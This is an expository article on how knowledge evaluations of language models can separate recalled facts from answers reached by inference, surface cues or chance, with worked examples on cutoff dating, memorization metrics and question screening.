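# Separating what a model inferred from what it remembered in knowledge evaluations

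## What a correct answer does and does not show

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, its training data, and can then answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers and AI companies measure what a model knows with knowledge evaluations, which are sets of factual questions with known answers. A correct answer does not prove that the model had stored the fact, so the score may not equal the share of those facts that the model has stored. The model may have learned the answer from its training data, but it may also have worked it out from other things it had learned, followed a hint in the wording of the question, or guessed correctly.

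A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" is right, but it may have stored her birthplace or only learned that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) show in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that the correct completion alone does not distinguish the two. Earlier studies of where models store facts relied on 1,209 statements that GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, completed correctly, and treated each correct completion as a sign of a stored fact. Saynova and colleagues judged 510 of the 1,209 likely to rest on shortcuts such as guessing from a name, and 365 to concern subjects too obscure for the model to have memorized. Both figures are estimates, since a name can suggest the right answer without the model having used it.

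The other case involves GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated knowledge cutoff of October 2023, the date after which its training data should contain little or nothing. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked it when President Biden met President Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. They then asked again, adding only an instruction before the question that said the model's knowledge cutoff was November 2023. This time it answered that the two had met on November 15, 2023, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in San Francisco. That is correct, and it seems to prove that the training data ran past the stated cutoff.

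Much of the answer was available beforehand, though. *Statement by Vice President Kamala Harris on Selection of San Francisco* (Harris, 2022) announced a year ahead that the APEC leaders would meet in the city in the week of November 12. On October 27, 2023, *Statement from Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre on President Biden's Travel* (Jean-Pierre, 2023) gave November 14 as the day Biden would travel there. Four days later the White House confirmed that he would meet Xi in San Francisco, but did not name a day (CBS News, *Biden and Xi to meet in San Francisco in November*). On November 8, AFP's *Biden-Xi meeting eyed November 15* (2023) reported the 15th as the date, citing unnamed sources. The formal announcement followed on November 10 (CBS News, *Biden to meet with Chinese President Xi Jinping Nov. 15*). Paleka and colleagues say in a footnote that they cannot confirm a leak, because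 the visit was already under discussion in October and the model could have guessed the most likely day.

How likely a guess was to be right depends on when the training data ended, and OpenAI's statements about that differ. The developer page, OpenAI's *GPT-4o*, gives October 1, 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says "up to October 2023". Neowin's *OpenAI improves STEM answers in updated GPT-4o model and increases emoji use* reports that OpenAI described its January 2025 update as moving the cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. If the data ended on October 1, it would have included the week, and a guess at the day would have had roughly a one in seven chance of being right, assuming the model predicted a meeting at all. If the data covered all of October, the day after Biden's arrival would have been an easy guess. If it covered part of November, it may have included the date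 itself. The added instruction also gave the month. The answer could therefore have come from memory or from a sensible guess, and its wording doesn't show which.

### Four routes to the same answer

Recall means giving an answer because training text stated it. Inference means working the answer out from other knowledge, such as a published schedule, a trend, or a base rate (how often an outcome occurs among cases of the same kind). Someone who has never heard of a particular by-election but knows that the sitting party usually holds such seats can name the winner more often than not.

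A surface cue is a feature of the wording or the answer options that lets a model find the right answer without knowing the fact. Lindgren's name is one example. Saynova and colleagues describe others, such as words shared by the subject and the answer, and the sentence frame itself. A model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "London" often follows "was born in", regardless of who Adam Doe is. Finally, a model can be right by chance, since one that has to guess a city will sometimes name the correct one.

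The border between cues and inference is somewhat arbitrary. "People with Swedish names are mostly born in Sweden" is a good base rate, and a human quiz player who used it would get credit for reasoning. A cue is distinct because it works on the words alone, so an invented person with a Swedish-sounding name would get the same answer. Saynova and colleagues instead sort completions into exact recall of a fact, shortcuts, guesswork and ordinary text that states no fact, with no separate category for inference.

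### What "remembered" means

"Remembered" is usually defined counterfactually: a model remembered an answer if it would have answered differently had it never trained on text stating the fact. Finding the fact in the training data is not enough to show this, because the model might have given the same answer without that text.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, put the idea into a formula. Let $A$ be a training procedure, $S$ a random subset of the training data, and $M(A(S), x)$ a measure of how well the resulting model predicts a document $x$. Then

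$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S'), x)],$$

that is, average performance on $x$ among models that trained on it, minus average performance among models that did not. To estimate this they trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, every model on a random quarter of the documents, and compared the models that had happened to see a given document with those that had not. A soup recipe scored 0.58: models that had seen it predicted 58 percentage points more of its tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly. Two notices about new stock options, near-copies of each other apart from the company and the figures, scored 0.04.

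The subtraction cancels out whatever the models could learn about $x$ from other texts. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on models that memorize private data, explains that this works because both groups of models learn from the same kind of text. The stock-option notices scored low because the models could learn the same thing from other copies, not because they had failed to learn the notices. The same problem arises with facts. Lindgren's birthplace, for example, appears in thousands of texts, so deleting one would change nothing. To test recall of a fact, $x$ has to stand for every text that states it, including paraphrases and translations.

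Suppose models trained with those texts complete the Lindgren sentence correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without them do so 70% of the time. Recall then accounts for 25 of the 95 percentage points, and the name and other clues account for the other 70.

Researchers have made that mistake with real data. A common rule counts a passage as memorized if it occurs in the training data and the model reproduces it with high probability. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, object that a model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" merely because John Doe is a common placeholder name. They checked whether each supposedly memorized ending was also likely after unrelated openings. In the largest OPT and Llama models they examined, between 55% and 90% of the passages counted as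 memorized under the older rule were common phrases of this sort. This check is a substitute for the counterfactual comparison, which they could run only on a small scale. Testing 50 passages required retraining 50 models, each tiny by current standards. For a frontier model, the counterfactual is well defined but can usually only be approximated.

Under this definition, an answer may not count as recall even if the model used a stored fact to produce it. A model may have stored Lindgren's birthplace and use it to answer, while also being able to infer the answer from her name. Removing the training texts that state her birthplace would not change the answer, so the counterfactual test does not classify it as recall. This is acceptable for most purposes, because evaluators want to know what difference the training text made, but anyone studying the model's internal workings needs a different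 test.

### Where recall and inference run together

When a model has no documents, it infers from what it remembers. To guess November 15, the model had to recall the week of the summit. An inferred answer is therefore one whose final statement was missing from the training data, and the model may have relied on memory for every other step.

A model can also infer an answer during training, before anyone asks the question. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further) on documents that each held only indirect evidence about a hidden fact, such as the behavior of an unnamed function. They then asked the models to state the fact, for instance by writing the function's code. Models could sometimes do this without any of the documents in the prompt. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reviews related findings, including that models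 can describe behaviors they acquired through fine-tuning. Such answers count as inference under the counterfactual definition because no text stated them, but from outside they look just like recall, since the model answers a short question immediately.

This ability was limited, at least in 2024. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models failed completely to combine two made-up facts learned from separate documents unless they could write out their reasoning. When both facts had appeared in the same document, Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, combined some of them without writing out its reasoning. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a quick answer without visible reasoning came from memory.

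Visible reasoning does not show that the model inferred the answer either. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it, without reasoning first, when given the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. The models failed to supply many stored facts when asked a plain question. When allowed to reason before answering, the models built for reasoning supplied 40–65% of these facts, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. The researchers conclude that reasoning mostly helps a model recall what it has already stored. However, they deliberately chose facts that are hard to guess, which partly explains why inference played such a small part. They use the term "inference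 without encoding" for cases where a model reasoned its way to a fact not counted as stored, but concede that some of these facts may have been stored and missed by their test.

A model may also remember only part of an event. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly says Anna Sawai won the drama actress award at the 76th Emmys but puts the ceremony on September 22 instead of September 15. Whether it "remembers the event" depends on whether the question is about the winner or the date. A model may even have read evidence about an outcome, such as the closing polls, but no report of the result. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) separates answer leakage from evidence leakage because evidence alone can considerably improve a supposed forecast.

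### Refusals, answer options and probabilities

How an evaluator scores answers affects which routes can contribute. GPT-4o in effect declined to answer the question about Biden and Xi at first, but one added sentence was enough to get the date, so a refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks the means to answer. Anthropic (2026) marks answers in one of its factual tests, which covers 41 subjects, as right, wrong or declined. On that test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Claude Sonnet 5 and slightly more wrong ones, so it declined less often. Some of the gain may therefore come from declining less often rather than from added knowledge, and the count of right answers is not enough to separate the two. Calderon and colleagues exclude unattempted answers and divide the number of correct answers by the total number of correct and incorrect ones. This is harmless in their data,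 where unattempted and only partly correct answers make up less than 5% of the total. For a model that declined half the questions, this method would measure accuracy only on the other half.

On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing earns 25%, and the options also provide cues and let the model eliminate answers it knows are false. They also make the task one of recognition rather than recall. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble when a question reversed the order in which the source gave the fact. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reversed questions were no harder when answer options were given. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that small models which almost never produce the right answer unaided, on questions such as who wrote a book, still rate it above a random wrong one at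 least half the time. Chance alone would give half, so rates near half are not evidence of memory, and higher rates could reflect either faint memory or a cue in the names.

Forecasting tests ask for a probability, and the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $y$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - y)^2.$$

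A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and $(0.8 - 0)^2 = 0.64$ if it does not. Suppose two models answer the same four questions. One forecasts 0.5 every time and scores 0.25 on each question, so its average is 0.25. The other remembers three of the outcomes and misremembers the fourth, with full confidence throughout. It scores 0, 0, 0 and 1, which also averages 0.25. Bhaskara and colleagues warn that similar Brier scores can come from a cautious model that knows little and from a confident one with faulty memories.

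### Which route an evaluation is after

No route is good or bad in itself. The same inference that ruins one test is the whole object of another.

| Evaluation | What it should measure | What spoils it |
|---|---|---|
| Dating a knowledge cutoff | Recall of dated events | Inference makes the cutoff look too late, refusals too early |
| Testing forecasting | Inference | Recall of the outcome |
| Assessing dangerous knowledge | Recall of hazardous facts; for some purposes inference too | Surface cues, chance and refusals |
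| Checking data removal | Whether recall has gone | Inference and cues hide a success, refusals hide a failure |

Developers' stated cutoffs are a starting point for dating a model's knowledge, but Paleka and colleagues note that companies publish them to tell users when answers become unreliable, and do not guarantee that the model saw nothing later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately from the training data cutoff. Both are June 2026 for that model, but they can differ. Anthropic's *Models overview* says that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was trained on web text through November 2024 and gives its knowledge cutoff as the end of October. Testing the model directly can also give the wrong date. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on the 2025 reform that redrew Vietnam's administrative map. Most models that know about the reform still give the old map when asked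 plainly, so a plain question would date their knowledge too early. A question that names the reform gets the new map, but an ordinary user typing in an old address would not see it.

The clean way to test forecasting is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes. Because this takes months or years, researchers often run a backtest instead, asking the model about past events as if from an earlier date. Zhang and Stadie give the example of whether a country will enter a recession by the last quarter of 2023. A model has to reason about this if its training ended before then, but a model trained later may just recall the result. This outcome leakage makes recall look like forecasting ability.

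Dangerous-knowledge tests inform decisions about safeguards. Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applies automated filters. To assess what such a person could get from the model, an evaluator should count both the hazardous facts it works out and those it recalls, since they are equally harmful. Only recall counts when the evaluator is checking whether a developer kept hazardous documents out of the training data. A right answer that the model picked from the phrasing of the options is not useful evidence for either assessment.

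Checking data removal is the most direct use of the counterfactual, because a model that has had a fact deleted should score the same as a model that never saw it. That score may be well above zero. For example, a model might still answer "Sweden" after a perfect deletion of everything ever written about Astrid Lindgren's birthplace. A score of zero doesn't show that the deletion worked, since a developer can get one by training the model to refuse, which leaves the fact in place.

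## Writing questions whose answers cannot be worked out

A right answer is strong evidence of recall only when the model had no other good way to get it. Evaluators therefore look for questions that a well-informed person would get wrong unless they had read the fact somewhere. Such questions are rarer than they look, because a model can infer the answer from a schedule, a short list of possible outcomes, a base rate, a name, the question's wording, or the fact that someone chose to ask it.

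### Schedules and short lists of outcomes

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) aims to find where a model's training data end by asking about news that nobody could have known before it came out. A language model drafted the questions from newspaper articles, but some drafts were useless because their answers could be known in advance. They asked, for example, for the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, the start of Rosh Hashanah in 2022 and the date of Queen Elizabeth II's state funeral. Anyone can look up the first two in a calendar, and the authorities announce the date of a state funeral beforehand. The remedy is to ask about something the schedule doesn't determine, such as the result of a match.

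A question can look open when a known schedule already determines its answer. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) describe a question they discarded from a forecasting test: which country would the Pan American Health Organization review alongside the United States at a measles meeting on April 13, 2026? The organization named Mexico in January 2026. But Canada had lost its measles-free status in November 2025, and the United States and Mexico were the two remaining countries close to twelve months of local transmission, the threshold for losing it. A web search using GPT-5.5 put the date by which the answer was clear at November 11, 2025. Goel and colleagues therefore date each question by the first day public evidence settled it, which may be months before the article that reported the answer.

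A question with few possible outcomes lets a model succeed by luck. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of who won the US Open women's semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula on September 4, 2025. A model that knows nothing about the match will be right half the time, even without answer options, because the question names both players. The score is harder to guess, and the same researchers approved a question about the score of Andy Murray's match against Matteo Berrettini at the 2023 Australian Open. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that ask for names and places because training on yes-or-no questions often rewards bad reasoning, since half of all guesses succeed.

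### Names, base rates and wording

The history of one early test shows how much names, base rates and wording can add to a score. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the LAMA probe, which turns a fact such as Dante's birthplace into a sentence with a gap, "Dante was born in ____". A model counts as knowing the fact if it ranks the right word first among about 21,000. The largest part of the probe has 34,039 facts covering 41 relations, such as place of birth, native language and manufacturer. BERT-large, a Google model among the best of its day but tiny by present standards, scored 32.3% on this part.

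Petroni and colleagues also calculated the score from always giving the most common answer for a relation, such as the same city for every birthplace. This baseline scored 22.0%, about two thirds of BERT-large's score. The comparison slightly favors the baseline, which uses the test's own answers to find the most common one. On one-to-one relations such as capital cities, BERT-large scored 74.5% and the baseline 1.8%, so base rates explain almost none of BERT-large's score there. On many-to-many relations, they scored 24.3% and 22.0%, so BERT-large's score is weak evidence of recall. Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT might have learned only which words tend to occur together.

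A model may also infer an answer from a person's name. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) compares BERT to a quiz contestant who correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but answers "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. BERT gave both of these answers. It also gave Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, who were both French speakers.

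Poerner and colleagues made two filters. The first deletes a question if the answer appears inside the subject's name, such as who produces the Fiat Multipla. It removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second applies to questions about people. For each part of the person's name, it has BERT complete a sentence such as "Jean is a common name in the following language", and it deletes the question if the right answer is among BERT's top three predictions. It removed 58% of the questions about native language.

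| Questions | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERT-base without spelled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| After deleting answers contained in names | 22.3 | 24.6 | 29.2 |
| After also deleting telling personal names | 20.2 | 23.0 | 28.2 |

The last column helps show whether scores fell simply because the filters removed the easy facts. For that column, Poerner and colleagues replaced each subject's name with a numerical code learned from Wikipedia's text and links. This version could not guess from spelling, and its score fell by only about one point. Most of BERT's drop therefore came from losing the clues in the names.

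The filters delete questions BERT could have guessed, even though it may also have stored some of the answers. The personal-name filter relies on BERT's own associations, so a tester would have to rerun it for another model.

Even after both filters, a model can answer some questions correctly by guessing the most common answers to a relation. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a second set of questions, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations as LAMA but with all the answers to a relation occurring equally often. The five most common answers to a relation cover 48% of its questions on average in LAMA and 8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT-large still favoured a few answers on WIKI-UNI, where its five most frequent made up 52% of its replies, compared with 58% on LAMA. Its score fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. Some of that fall may have another cause,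 since a set in which small towns are the answer as often as London probably also asks about more obscure people.

Cao and colleagues then removed the subject and gave BERT a sentence with two gaps, "____ was born in ____". For more than half of the relations, the distribution of BERT's answers without a subject had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution of its answers when the subject was included. They call this guided guessing, in which the sentence frame supplies a range of likely answers and the subject shifts it somewhat.

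Wording affects scores for the same reason. When Cao and colleagues tested BERT on people's citizenship with the prompt "x is y citizen", it got none right. With "x returned to y", which an automatic search had found, it got 43.6%. On where people had worked, BERT scored 40.3% with "x was born in y" and only 11.0% with "x used to work in y". The higher-scoring prompts express the relation less well, but they lead BERT to produce words that happen to be common answers in LAMA. A tester who tries several wordings and keeps the highest-scoring one may be selecting for good guessing.

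Questions that language models write from news articles can contain their own answers. Chandak and colleagues told the model that wrote their questions not to reveal the answers, yet over 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer word for word. A second model removed about 90% of these leaks by rewriting or rejecting the questions, and a plain text search caught the rest. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on questions without leaks made it better at forecasting, but training it on 30,000 of the original questions made it worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

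### When the choice of question gives the answer away

A tester can find all of these faults by reading the questions and counting the answers. Leakage through selection is harder to see, because each question may look fair on its own. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040, and who already knows the answer. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet be sure that it was no.

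Backtests can put a model in the same position. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so in 2025 only "no" could have been confirmed. A model can infer this from the test date, even if its training data never mentioned her death in 2022. Researchers can avoid this problem by using only questions for which every possible outcome could be checked at the time of the test. Under that rule, the question about the Queen became usable in April 2026.

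Paleka and colleagues looked for this fault in published datasets. In a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues, at least 3.8% of the questions had been settled early and needed no forecasting, such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" In a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that the answer had come by August 2024. The true shares may be higher, and even small shares can matter when two forecasters have similar scores.

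Questions written after the fact reveal more about their answers. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so the answer to a yes-or-no question drawn from an article tends to be "yes". Paleka and colleagues cite a question from a dataset by Dai and colleagues on whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A forecaster who saw this question in October should say no, since almost no event that specific happens, but one who knows that the question came from a newspaper should say yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate, subjectively by their own account, that over 90% of the questions in the dataset are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

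Selection also removes questions. If a company closes early in 2025, few journalists write about it afterwards, so nobody generates a question about its third-quarter revenue that year. That question would have been reasonable to ask in 2024, and the correct answer would have been zero.

To measure how much such patterns reveal about the answers, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small model from 2021, on earlier questions from the dataset by Dai and colleagues and tested it on later ones. The model was given no articles, and the events could not have been in its training data. The paper's main text gives an accuracy of over 80% on yes-or-no questions, while its appendix gives up to 80% on questions with four options, where chance is 25%. Either figure is far above what a model this weak could reach by forecasting. When Paleka and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with a newer question-writing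 model and better instructions, DeBERTa still reached 55% on four-option questions. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two sites where people write forecasting questions before the outcome is known, it reached 55% and 59% respectively, where chance is 50%.

One partial fix is to pair each question with a near-copy that has the opposite answer, though the paired questions are often still too specific to sound natural. A tester can do better by drawing events from a list that existed before the outcomes did, such as a fixture list or the candidates on a ballot. Open-ended questions can also give away outcomes. Chandak and colleagues give the example of asking who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025. This reveals that parliament confirmed somebody by that date, so it would give away the answer to any other question in the set about whether the vote succeeded.

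### Dating a cutoff with screened questions

Pęzik and colleagues did most of their screening by hand. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped each day's items by topic, and selected stories covered by an average of ten outlets. Events covered this widely probably appear in the training data of any model whose data extend to that week. A language model drafted 8,415 candidate questions from these stories. The researchers checked every one and kept 1,713, about one in five. They withhold the final set to keep it out of training data, but their published examples show how they decided which questions to keep.

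| Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|
| The date on which the actor Adan Canto died (January 8, 2024) | The date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 |
| Who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024 (Brian Thompson of UnitedHealthcare) | The name of Duke University's basketball coach, from a 2021 article |
| The date on which Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive (November 20, 2022) | The winner of the 2021 Grand National, from an April 2022 article |
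| What Arthur Conan Doyle was doing according to the 1921 census (apparently holding a séance) | The role Volodymyr Zelensky voiced in the Ukrainian release of *Paddington*, from a 2022 article |

Several of the rejected questions are hard to guess but concern old news. The Grand National result was a year old when the article appeared, so a model whose training data ended in 2021 could know it. The accepted column is also open to criticism, because anyone who knows that Conan Doyle was a famous spiritualist could reasonably guess a séance.

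Each model answers all 1,713 questions, about seven for each week of news. Each is instructed not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it does not know. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, scores each answer against a reference, giving 0 for no overlap, 1 for partial overlap and 2 for full agreement. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa, which measures chance-corrected agreement, was 0.81 and 0.83).

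The researchers then put the scores in order of date and look for a sudden fall with an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time). PELT splits a series into stretches, each with its own average, and decides for itself how many there are. In its usual form for detecting changes in an average, it minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1}\ \sum_{t \in \text{stretch } i} (y_t - \bar{y}_i)^2 + \beta m,$$

where $y_t$ is the score on question $t$, $\bar{y}_i$ is the average score in stretch $i$, and $m$ is the number of splits. The constant $\beta$ is a charge for each split, without which the algorithm would put every question in a stretch of its own.

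Suppose eight questions, in order of date, score 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0. Without a split, the average is 1, and the squared distances from it add up to 6. With a split after the fourth question, the averages are 1.75 and 0.25, and the squared distances add up to 1.5. The split reduces the total by 4.5, so it is worth making if $\beta$ is less than 4.5. The date of the split is then the estimated cutoff.

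A few lucky guesses don't stop the method from working, because it detects a change in the average. A version of Mistral Small that was trained further in Poland got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff (7.9%) and half marks on another 10.7%, but PELT still found the boundary. Pęzik and colleagues attribute these marks to guesses and grading errors. A grader might give credit for "George Foreman is still alive as of 2025" when the question asks for the date he died.

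The detected dates match the developers' own dates for some models and not for others.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Detected falls | Average score before the first fall | Refusals after the last fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 1.67 | 77% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | 1.46 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25 | 95% |
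| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72 | 32% |

Grok-4 is the benchmark's clearest success. The benchmark's cutoff estimate agreed with the date given by the developer, xAI, whereas Grok-4, when asked directly, put its cutoff in 2023, a year too early. GPT-4o's results also show a clear fall, on October 29, 2023, but this does not settle whether its answer about the Biden-Xi meeting came from memory. GPT-4o refused 99% of the questions after that date, and in the earlier test about the meeting, adding one sentence was enough to stop it refusing. The fall may therefore mark where the model starts refusing to answer, and its training data may still include some later text.

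The benchmark placed the cutoff of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, ten months before the declared one. Pęzik and colleagues conclude that the model's reliable knowledge ends in September 2023, even if its training data go further. This is plausible because people keep writing about an event for years, so events in the last months before any cutoff have had the least time to be written about. The method finds the point where stored answers become scarce, which can be well before the date of the last training document.

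The February 2023 fall for Claude Sonnet 4 is harder to interpret. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such early falls may reflect separate phases of training. But their results show a fall in the same month for more than ten models from nine developers, including Google, Meta, Mistral and Moonshot, and nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training phase at the same time. They may all have used web data that thins out at that point, or the questions may become harder there. If the share of guessable questions changes from one month to the next, the scores will rise or fall abruptly for reasons unrelated to training data, so screening has to be equally strict for every period.

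### Events nobody could have predicted

Hand-picking depends on a reader's feeling for what is guessable. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, replace that feeling with a stated assumption. They write an outcome $Y$ as

$$Y = \mu(X; I) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu(X; I)$ is the best possible forecast from a text $X$ and all the information $I$ available at the time, and $\varepsilon$ is the part that no forecaster could have foreseen. However clever a model is, its forecasts cannot correlate with $\varepsilon$ if it has only $X$ and $I$. If they do correlate, the model has seen something later. The trick is to find outcomes that consist almost entirely of $\varepsilon$.

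Close elections are one source of questions whose answers cannot be worked out. Sarkar and Vafa gave Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, short biographies of the two leading candidates in each of 732 contested US House races between 2014 and 2022, and asked it to name the likelier winner. Many races are easy to predict, so overall accuracy is weak evidence that the model remembered the results. But it was still right 70–80% of the time in races with a margin of between 0.5% and 2%, whose results economists commonly treat as random. Anyone who repeats the test should use biographies written before the vote, because a later edit could reveal the winner.

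In their other test, they gave the same model the openings of 1,000 company earnings calls from September to November 2019 and had it predict each firm's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the replies. The model could not have inferred that name by reasoning about 2019, because it had not been coined yet. The words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of the replies, compared with 2.2% when the model predicted risks for 2019 from calls held in 2018. This result is weaker evidence, since a careful analyst could have listed a pandemic as a risk in 2019.

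Sarkar and Vafa describe their tests as one-sided. A positive result proves that later information reached the model, as long as the event really was unpredictable, but a negative result proves little because a model may fail to recall an election that its training data covered. They also point out that leakage can occur without text from after the event. If developers train a model only on news about firms that survived to a later date, the training data will contain too little about small firms that did badly and closed, and the model will overrate small firms even if every article is old.

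### A screening procedure

These methods combine into a procedure for anyone who needs questions that test recall.

1. Choose events from a list that existed before their outcomes, and use only questions for which every possible outcome would be checkable by now.
2. Find the first date on which public evidence settled the answer, and date the question by that.
3. Write down the plausible answers. If there are only a handful, ask about another detail of the event.
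4. Search the question for the answer, then delete the subject's name and see whether a model still gives the same reply.
5. Count the answers across the whole set, and remove questions until no answer is common enough to be a good standing guess.
6. Train a small classifier on some of the questions and test it on the rest. A score well above chance means that cues remain.
7. Give a capable model only articles from before the event, and drop the question if they are enough to answer it.
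8. Put the remaining questions to a model too old to know the answers.

For the seventh step, a tester can borrow a method from forecasting research. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to judge whether earlier news articles would let a competent forecaster form a sound view of a question. The articles stop two days before the question closes, and the model rates them as sufficient, partial or insufficient. A tester of recall would keep the questions rated insufficient, whereas forecasting researchers want those with enough evidence. Goel and colleagues similarly removed questions that models could answer confidently with a search that stopped in June 2025.

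The trial run in the last step needs a model that certainly has no information about the event. Stated training cutoffs are not reliable enough, but as Paleka and colleagues note, a model cannot have learned anything after its release date unless the developer later adds facts to its standing instructions. A strong open model released before the event is therefore a good choice. Researchers have also trained models specifically to have strict cutoff dates. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes monthly versions for the same years with up to 4 billion parameters. These models are very small and will miss inferences that a current model makes easily, so a question they cannot answer may still be guessable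 by a current model. A screened set of questions also becomes less reliable over time, because newer models can infer more from the same clues.

Dropping every question that the old model gets right can also mislead. Suppose that guessing has a one in ten chance of success on each of 1,000 questions. The old model gets about 100 right, the tester deletes those, and the old model now scores zero on the remaining 900. But a different model that guesses would still get about 90 of them right, because the deletions removed only the questions that the old model happened to guess correctly. It is safer to run several old models several times each, delete only the questions they get right repeatedly, and measure how often guessing still succeeds using a model that was not used for screening.

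Strict screening removes most candidate questions. Goel and colleagues started from more than 10,000 articles and ended with 330 questions. Chandak and colleagues kept 7% of about 745,000 candidates. In one late step, they removed questions with numerical answers, which cut the set from 150,500 to 62,279.

The larger drawback is that the surviving questions no longer represent ordinary knowledge. People mostly want to know facts that are connected to other things they know, and names, base rates and schedules make those facts easier to guess. The surviving questions tend to be about sudden deaths, exact scores and the dates of surprise announcements. The LLMLagBench questions also come entirely from British and American news outlets, a third of them from *The Independent*. Models store unpredictable details less reliably, as gpt-oss-120b's average of 0.72 out of 2 suggests, even for the years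 it should know best. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model, averaged 0.04 over the whole period, which was too low for a fall in its scores to be detected.

A screened set therefore suits comparisons, such as one model before and after a date, or two models on the same facts. It is a poor measure of how much a model has stored of the facts people ordinarily ask about. To estimate that, a tester does better to keep the guessable questions and subtract the score expected from guessing.

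## Using unseen and invented events to measure what guessing earns

Suppose a model has stored the answers to a share $r$ of the questions in a test and guesses at the rest. Its guesses succeed at a rate $g$, the guessing floor, which is the share of questions it would answer correctly with no memory of the answers. Guessing in this sense covers inference and surface cues as well as luck. The model's accuracy $a$ is then

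$$a = r + (1 - r)g,$$

and solving for $r$ gives the correction for guessing:

$$r = \frac{a - g}{1 - g}.$$

Say a model answers 68% of 400 questions about past events correctly, and 20% of 200 matched questions about events it cannot have read about. Then $r = (0.68 - 0.20)/(1 - 0.20) = 0.60$. Both percentages come from samples, so the estimate has a standard error of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n_a(1-g)^2} + \frac{(1-a)^2\,g(1-g)}{n_g(1-g)^4}},$$

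where $n_a$ and $n_g$ are the numbers of questions in the two sets. Here it is 0.032, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.66. The interval should be wider if several questions concern the same event, because their answers are not independent.

The estimate of $r$ depends heavily on the floor. If the model had answered 50% of the unseen questions correctly, the same 68% would give $r = 0.36$, with an interval of about 0.23 to 0.49.

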